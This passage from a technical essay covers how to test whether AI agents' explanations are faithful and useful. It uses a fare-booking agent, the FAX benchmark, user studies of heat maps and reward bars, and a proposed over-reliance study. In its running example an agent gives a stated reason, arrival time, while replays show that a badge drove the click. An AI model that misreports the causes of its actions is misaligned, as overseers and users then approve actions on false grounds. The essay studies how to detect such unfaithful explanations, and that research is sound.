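In the replays above, the badge, which appears only in the screenshot, accounts for 0.675 of the 0.90, or 75%. The other 25% can't be divided between the two places that show the arrival times, because the developer changed both at once.

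In later work on models that generate text, Parcalabescu and Frank found that the text contributed more than the image on every task they examined. Images contributed more when a model wrote its explanation than when it gave its answer. They also compared the inputs each model used for its answer and its explanation, and found most of the vision-language models less self-consistent than text-only ones. A mismatch is a warning that the explanation may have a different basis from the answer. A match is weaker evidence, since a model could rely on the same input both times and never mention it.

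### Scoring an explanation by its predictions

A faithful explanation should let someone predict what the agent will do on a changed page. "It clicks the earliest refundable fare under $400" predicts C on the first two pages in the replay table and B on the last two, which is correct in 19 + 6 + 5 + 19 = 49 of 80 replays (61%). "It clicks the fare with the badge" predicts C, B, C and B, which is correct in 67 of 80 (84%). No rule that gives one answer per page could do better, because the agent doesn't always act the same way on the same page. An explanation's score should therefore be compared with 84% rather than 100%.

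*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark on this idea. (This is a different group from Kim and colleagues in the driving research.) The benchmark tests language-model agents that explain other models, so it is not direct evidence about agents that explain themselves. The agents explain three models that play Crafter, an open-world survival game. One model learned to seek diamonds, another to hoard items and the third to avoid attacking monsters. Each of the 41 scenarios has one of these models, a game state and a question, such as why the model made a pickaxe and not a sword.

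To score an explanation, a language model uses it to write five predictions, each stating a change to the game state and the action the player should then take. Software makes each change and runs the player, so the language model doesn't decide the results. The score is the share of predictions that come true.

The FAX system tests explanations before showing them to anyone. It drafts an explanation and splits it into claims. For each doubtful claim, it makes up to three test calls, which edit the game state or look for changes that alter the agent's action. It keeps the claims that pass, removes or rewrites the ones that fail, and omits or hedges the rest.

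| What produced the explanation | Correct predictions | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| A language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| A language model with tools | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| The same, asked to reflect on its draft | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 |

Asking the model to reconsider its draft, called reflection, made almost no difference. On identical drafts, FAX scored 0.22 higher than reflection, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.28. The language model that rated informativeness gave nearly the same ratings to an explanation that is right 17% of the time and one that is right 46% of the time.

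Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may favour FAX. The predictions depend on what each explanation contains, so an explanation that reports a few simple, already tested behaviours leads to easier predictions. FAX also tests its claims by editing states, which is how the benchmark scores them. The comparison did not include a version that could query the player as often as FAX without targeting particular claims. More than half of FAX's predictions were still wrong.

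FAX's rule for rejecting claims also fails when either of two items is enough to cause the action. The rule treats a claim that an item is critical as refuted if removing that item leaves the action unchanged. Removing either item leaves the other to cause the same action, so FAX rejects both claims.

The same study shows that a familiar task can make a benchmark unreliable. On three standard datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, a language model with no access to the classifier scored 0.74 by relying on general knowledge, compared with 0.70 for FAX and 0.50 for guessing. Kim and colleagues then removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained it. FAX scored 0.71, while the language model without access fell to 0.60 in the paper's table, or 0.68 in its text. A fare benchmark would have the same weakness if every agent in it sensibly chose the earliest fare, since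 a reader could predict the agents' clicks without any explanation.

A benchmark closer to multimodal agents may follow. *Towards Trustworthy Multimodal AI Systems*, Agarwal's summary of a conference talk, announces one that scores explanations of vision-language models on faithfulness and plausibility, but gives no results.

### What agents make harder

Because the agent's choices vary between attempts, the developer would need roughly 50 to 60 replays per condition, not 20, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true drop from 0.95 to 0.75. Alternating between conditions helps an unannounced model update affect all of them equally. A developer who tries many edits also has to report the ones that had no apparent effect, because one in twenty edits with no real effect will look significant at the usual 5% level.

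**Delayed effects.** The fare agent might see the badge, write "C looks best" in its notes, open another page to check baggage rules, and click C three steps later. Removing the badge just before the click would have no effect, because the badge has already done its work. The developer has to make the edit at the step t where the badge first appears, regenerate everything after it, and measure the action k steps later:

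Δₖ = P(aₜ₊ₖ = click C | edit at t) − P(aₜ₊ₖ = click C | no edit)

The next test is to put the original note back into the edited run. If the agent goes back to clicking C, the edit can affect the agent's choice through the note. This test is harder in longer runs, because the agent may take a different path after the edit and never reach the same decision. The report should still count those runs.

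Covering the badge with a blank rectangle creates an unnatural input, and the agent might respond as if the page had failed to load. Editing the page's code and rendering it again avoids this problem. Atrey and colleagues avoided it by redrawing the game. A harmless edit of similar size, such as rewording the badge without changing its meaning, shows how much the agent reacts to editing itself. Manalu and colleagues used paraphrases for this purpose in their driving study.

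Some actions can't be repeated for a test. A developer can't buy the same airline ticket 80 times, and the prices will have changed by the second attempt anyway. The replay therefore has to run on stored pages and stop at the proposed click. If the agent requests a page that nobody saved, the software can stop the replay or simulate a response, but the result then depends on the simulator as well as the agent. Robot actions are even harder to replay, because an object such as a cup never returns to exactly the same place.

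Language models are convenient for checking thousands of explanations, but they can be unreliable judges. The one that Vineis and colleagues tested approved many explanations that a person rejected. Kim and colleagues' method is safer because the language model turns an explanation into predictions, which are then checked against the target model's behaviour. The judge can still misread a claim or propose an impossible edit, and a smaller judge gave lower scores overall, though FAX still ranked first. Someone should check a sample of the predictions by hand before relying on the overall score.

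### A minimum test report

The list below is a proposal based on these tests and their weaknesses. It covers one explanation of one action.

| What to report | For the fare agent |
|---|---|
| The explanation as a claim that a test could disprove | "It clicks the earliest refundable fare under $400" |
| The agent's version and settings, and the step where each replay starts | The stored state before the agent reads the results page |
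| Every edit, with the modalities it changes | Badge moved in the screenshot; arrival times swapped in the screenshot and the text |
| A harmless edit, to measure the reaction to editing | The badge reworded without a change in meaning (not yet done) |
| At least one rival cause, tested alone and together with the stated one | The badge |
| Counts and intervals for every condition, including failed replays | 19, 6, 15 and 1 of 20 |
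| Correct predictions, compared with a rival explanation and the ceiling | 61%, compared with 84% for both |
| Hits and false alarms on planted causes, if a general method produced the explanation | Not applicable to the agent's own message |
| What nobody tested | Price, refundability and the order of the fares |

A developer could reasonably call an explanation faithful if every cause it names has an effect that is unlikely to be due to chance, it omits no tested cause with a similar or larger effect, and its predictions come close to the ceiling. The developer should set the thresholds before running the replays. Even then, that judgment applies only to this action, this version of the agent and the causes tested.

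The fare agent's own explanation fails, because it leaves out the badge and predicts poorly. A replacement that the replays do support would read:

> In 80 replays, the position of the "Recommended" badge had the largest effect on which fare the agent clicked. Arrival time appeared to have a smaller effect. We did not test price, refundability or the order of the fares.

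## Testing whether people understand the agent better

The replays support the fare agent's new explanation, but they don't show whether it would help anyone. A user could read that the badge matters more than the arrival time and still approve a bad purchase. The agent's original reason failed the replay test, but it sounds sensible and might persuade most people to pay. Testing whether people understand the agent better requires having them read the explanation and measuring what they can do afterward.

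Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, cite studies in which explanations did well on technical tests but gave users little they could act on. They interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers about imagined decisions, such as choosing a drug dose with an AI system's advice. From the interviews, they listed 60 actions people might take based on 12 kinds of information. These included practical steps, such as calling a pharmacist, and changes of belief. When asked what they would do with information about the variables a model used, one doctor said they would probably trust the application more. More trust would be a bad outcome if the recommendation were wrong. The list can help a developer decide what to measure, but the interviews did not test whether the actions led to better decisions.

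### What to measure

| Outcome | Task for the participant | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Say which fare the agent will click on a new page | Share correct, compared with people who saw no explanation |
| Fault finding | Pick the step where a failed run went wrong | Share who pick the right step, compared with guessing |
| Acceptance | Approve or reject a proposed purchase | Share of right purchases approved and share of wrong ones rejected, reported separately |
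| Time and effort | None beyond the other tasks | Seconds per decision, and tasks left unfinished |

These outcomes can differ. Someone who predicts that the agent will click the badge might not notice that the badge is on a non-refundable fare. Ratings of trust and satisfaction can't replace measuring these outcomes, because people can be satisfied with a false explanation, and more trust is an improvement only when it is warranted.

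### Heat maps and reward bars

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested two visual explanations on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom was majoring in computer science or had taken an AI course. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack an object in one of four areas of a map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points if it or its allies were harmed.

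One group saw heat maps, another saw reward bars (the agent's estimates of the future points from each source), a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target, then saw what it did, along with their group's explanation, if any. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct ideas.

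People who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Anderson and colleagues conclude that a significant improvement required the combination. They don't report a comparison between both explanations and reward bars alone, so this result doesn't show that the combination was better than reward bars alone. When the researchers pooled the groups, reward bars had a clear benefit (p = 0.012), while the evidence for heat maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

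The descriptions also showed what people had learned from each kind of explanation:

| What participants noticed about the agent | Mentioned it | Had seen the relevant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It tries to maximise its total score | 46 | 36 saw reward bars |
| It considers future points | 13 | 9 saw reward bars |
| It expects penalties that it should not expect | 8 | 8 saw reward bars |
| It behaves differently when close to dying | 15 | 10 saw heat maps |

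About half of the participants saw each kind of explanation, so 9 of 13 and 10 of 15 could easily be chance. Eight of eight is less likely to be chance, and those eight people had found a real fault in the agent's estimates, so this is the study's best evidence that an explanation can help people find faults.

The prediction results were much less encouraging. No group improved over the 14 decisions. On three of them, the group that saw both explanations did worst and the group that saw neither did best. One person who saw no explanation correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some people who saw both tried to account for everything they had seen. On two other decisions, the agent's choice was counter-intuitive, and no group did better than guessing.

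At every decision, showing both heat maps and reward bars also added more time over no explanation than the sum of what each added alone. The group that saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. Perhaps people were trying to reconcile the two displays as well as read them.

All the explanations were visual, so the experiment didn't test pictures combined with written reasons. It also had no group that saw extra pictures without explanations. Such a group matters because, in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), plain screenshots helped people predict a Pacman agent's behaviour as much as heat maps did.

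### Choosing which moments to show

A heat map explains one moment, so someone has to decide which moments people see. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, first published in 2021, Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested how much this choice matters. They trained three Pacman agents with different rewards. One received the normal game rewards, another was rewarded only for eating power pills, and the third received an extra penalty when ghosts caught it.

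The 133 online participants watched short video summaries of each agent, built around five moments. For some people, software picked the moments at random. For others, it picked varied moments in which the choice of action mattered most, using

I(s) = Q(s, best action) − Q(s, second-best action)

where Q is the agent's estimate of its future reward. A large gap means the agent expected to lose a lot by choosing differently. Half of each group also saw heat maps over the video.

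Participants described each agent's strategy and picked the objects that mattered most to it. They also chose which of two agents should play on their behalf, and earned a bonus if they chose the one that scored more points.

| Moments | Heat maps | Score for picking important objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important | No | 2.50 | 70% |
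| Important | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Showing people important moments instead of random ones made more difference than adding heat maps. None of the benefits of heat maps was statistically significant, although two came close. With random moments, heat maps may have helped people choose the better agent (p = 0.06). With important moments, they may have improved people's written descriptions of the agent's strategy (p = 0.09), mainly because more people noticed that the agent attended to the area around Pacman.

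Heat maps may even have made people's understanding worse. The score for picking objects fell from 1.50 to 0.73 when people saw heat maps with random moments. The researchers tested only for an improvement and reported p = 0.965, so a test for a decline would give a p-value of about 0.035. With this many comparisons, the drop could still be due to chance.

Huber and colleagues suggest that people struggled to follow the highlighting in a moving video and did not know how to interpret it. One participant was unsure whether an agent that "looked" around more was better or worse. The maps themselves may also have been part of the problem. When the researchers randomised the agent's weights, they found that the maps did not adequately reflect the final layers, which turn what the agent has detected into a choice of action. Such maps can show that the agent attended to a ghost, but they don't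 reliably show why it went left instead of right.

The equivalent summary for a screen agent is a selection of steps from a long run. It should include the decision to click C, but probably not scrolling past an advert. A language-model agent usually has no Q values to rank its steps by, so a developer could rank them by how hard they are to undo, or by how much they affected the outcome, estimated by replaying the run.

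### When people do better without feeling better

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) replaced the heat maps with reward bars. They ran one experiment with 127 people and a driving game, and another with 159 people and Pacman. Participants had to work out what each agent valued, such as whether it preferred speed or staying in the right-hand lane.

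People who saw reward bars did significantly better in both games. Selecting important moments helped only in Pacman, and combining the two was no better overall than reward bars with random moments. The combination may have helped when an agent's preferences were similar in strength. For a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people who saw both were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for reward bars with random moments. This is weak evidence because the intervals overlap (41–69% and 34–54%).

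The task favoured reward bars, which showed something close to the answer. Participants who saw the bars were also shown still images, while the others watched videos, so the format may explain part of the difference.

Participants' ratings did not always match their performance. In the driving game, satisfaction and confidence were the same across groups, even though reward bars improved performance. In Pacman, people who saw only the important moments were about as satisfied as people with reward bars, but did much worse at identifying what the agents valued. In the earlier Pacman study, however, seeing the important moments raised both satisfaction and scores on the object task. A developer therefore can't tell whether ratings are misleading without also measuring performance.

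### Counterfactual simulatability

*Simulatability* is how well someone given an explanation can predict what the agent will do in a new case. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defines a version of it for language models. A model receives an input x and returns an output and an explanation e, which the reader uses to form a mental model h. For a new input x′, h(x′) is the output the reader expects, or ⊥ if the explanation gives no basis for a prediction. A good explanation has *generality*, meaning it lets the reader predict the model's output for inputs other than x, and *precision*, meaning those predictions are correct.

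For the fare agent, a simple calculation uses

precision = correct predictions / predictions made

coverage = predictions made / pages tested

Coverage is a rough stand-in for generality. Suppose a reader applies three explanations to the same ten new pages, two of which have no badge:

| Explanation | Predictions made | Correct | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It clicks the fare with the badge" | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
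| "It clicks the earliest refundable fare under $400" | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| "If only one fare is refundable, it clicks that one" | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.1 |

The last explanation has perfect precision but is almost useless, so a study has to report both numbers.

A test should also measure how well people predict the agent's actions without an explanation. If someone who knows the user's request can already predict six of the ten clicks, the second explanation adds nothing. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) collected predictions before and after people saw the explanation, whereas the 2023 study tested people only with explanations. A separate group should predict twice without an explanation, because people may improve just by thinking about the same pages again.

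The 2026 study uses language models as well as people to make the predictions. Models are cheaper, but even if a model can apply an explanation correctly, a person may not be able to.

The definition can be extended to explanations that contain images. Let the input be x = (u, v), where u is the page text and v is the screenshot, and let the explanation be a sentence with a marked screenshot. As with replays, the test pages should change the text, the image or both. Scoring precision separately for each type of change shows what the picture adds. For example, a sentence about arrival times may help people predict the agent's behavior when the times change but not when the badge moves.

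Readers can also misunderstand a picture without the test revealing it. Someone who sees a box around the badge in the third row could conclude that the agent clicks the badge, or that it clicks the third row. If the badge is still in the third row on a new page, the reader would predict the same click either way. Some test pages therefore need to have the badge in another row.

### Over-reliance on explanations

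A person relies too much on an agent when they accept actions they should have rejected. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations can worsen this overreliance. People worked on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and their final answers were no more accurate than when they saw the advice without explanations. The study predates today's agents and tested only single answers, but approving an agent's purchase is a similar decision.

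Overall accuracy can hide the problem. In this invented example, a user reviews 100 proposed purchases, 20 of them wrong:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right purchases approved | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong purchases rejected | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 76% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.70 | 0.575 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates:

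B = ½ [P(approve | right) + P(reject | wrong)]

Balanced accuracy is 0.5 for someone who approves everything. Here the explanations lead the user to approve 12 more right purchases and 8 more wrong ones. This raises ordinary accuracy because most purchases are right, but it lowers balanced accuracy because the user has become less able to tell right purchases from wrong ones. If a wrong purchase is more than one and a half times as bad as a missed right one, the explanations have left the user worse off.

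Jang and Sundar describe several ways agents could encourage over-reliance. Users may trust part of an agent because the interface labels it a specialist, such as a "refund expert". They may also accept a result because it fits what they already believe. And if they see the agent as merely carrying out their wishes, they are less likely to question its decisions. A test can vary these factors separately, for example by showing the same explanation with and without the specialist label.

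### Supervising an agent while it works

The game experiments let people study one decision at a time, and Anderson and colleagues allowed eight minutes for most decisions. Someone supervising an agent on a website may have only seconds before the next click, and has to notice a problem without knowing in advance whether there is one. High scores in the game experiments may therefore be weak evidence of how well people can supervise an agent live.

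Low intervention rates could reflect awkward controls rather than a poor explanation. Jang and Sundar report that ChatGPT's agent mode let users pause the agent or take over the browser, but not give it an instruction partway through. A user who understood that the agent had misread a date would still have had to fix the booking by hand.

A supervision test should therefore plant errors at known steps, such as a misread date or travel insurance that nobody requested. It can then compare people who see the plan in advance, live screenshots, a log of actions, or some combination. Besides errors caught and false alarms, it should record the delay:

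delay = step of the intervention − step of the error

A four-step delay may not matter if the agent is still comparing fares, but even a one-step delay is too long if the next step is payment.

Supervision also has to be worth the time. If booking a flight by hand takes six minutes, watching the agent takes two, and one run in five needs five minutes of repairs, the agent saves 6 − 2 − (1/5 × 5) = 3 minutes per booking on average. An explanation that takes three more minutes to read and prevents no repairs would cancel that saving.

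People rated written accounts in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* and gave their opinions in the robot study with clashing explanations. Those ratings and opinions don't show whether anyone would catch an error in time to stop it.

### A proposed study

None of these experiments compares written reasons, marked images and the two combined on a decision that a user of a screen agent would face. The study proposed here would make that comparison and also test whether people can tell a true explanation from a convincing false one.

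The researchers build two agents that choose fares, each with a known habit. Agent 1 compares fares but sometimes misreads an arrival time. Agent 2 picks fares that have a badge. The researchers confirm both habits with replays before the study starts. They then select 12 stored decisions from each agent, eight right and four wrong. They use only decisions in which the clicked fare has a badge, so that either habit could explain the click.

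**Groups.** Everyone sees the user's request, the plain screenshot and the proposed click. Each participant also sees one of the following:

| Group | What it adds |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Text | A sentence giving the true cause |
| Image | Boxes around the true cause, without words |
| Both | The true sentence and the matching boxes |
| False version of both | A sentence and matching boxes that give the other agent's habit as the cause |

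In the false version, every fact about the page is correct and only the stated cause is wrong. The words and boxes also agree with each other, so participants can't detect the problem by looking for a mismatch.

The main outcome is each participant's balanced accuracy in approving or rejecting all 24 purchases. The researchers compare the group with both true parts to each of the four other groups.

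**Sample size.** The number of people per group is

n = 2 (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, set at 0.05, and σ is how much balanced accuracy varies between people, assumed to be 0.15. z₂ is 0.84, which gives a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of that size. z₁ is 2.50 because the usual 5% error rate is divided among four comparisons. The study therefore needs 201 people per group, or 1,005 in total. Recruiting about 1,120 would allow for losing one in ten. A pilot should check σ first, because if it were 0.20 the study would need 357 people per group.

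After the purchases, which involve no real money, participants also predict what each agent will click on eight new pages, some with the badge in a different row. In four longer runs, they pick the step where the agent went wrong. Software records the time they take, and they rate their trust and satisfaction at the end. The researchers then tell the participants about the false explanations.

If the group with both text and the marked image does at least 0.05 better than the text group, the image is probably worth adding, provided it doesn't take much longer to read. If there is no clear difference, the researchers should report the interval. With 201 people per group, an ordinary 95% interval would extend about 0.03 on either side of the estimate, so a result near zero would rule out a benefit of 0.05.

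The comparison between true and false explanations matters most for safety. If people do equally well with both, they are probably not using the stated cause to decide. If the false explanation also leads them to approve more wrong purchases than they would with no explanation, a convincing explanation is worse than none for this task.

Participants in the study would probably be more alert than ordinary users, because one purchase in three is wrong, far more than people would tolerate from a real agent. A follow-up could make errors rarer and run over several weeks, to see whether people keep reading the explanations after the agent has been right fifty times in a row.
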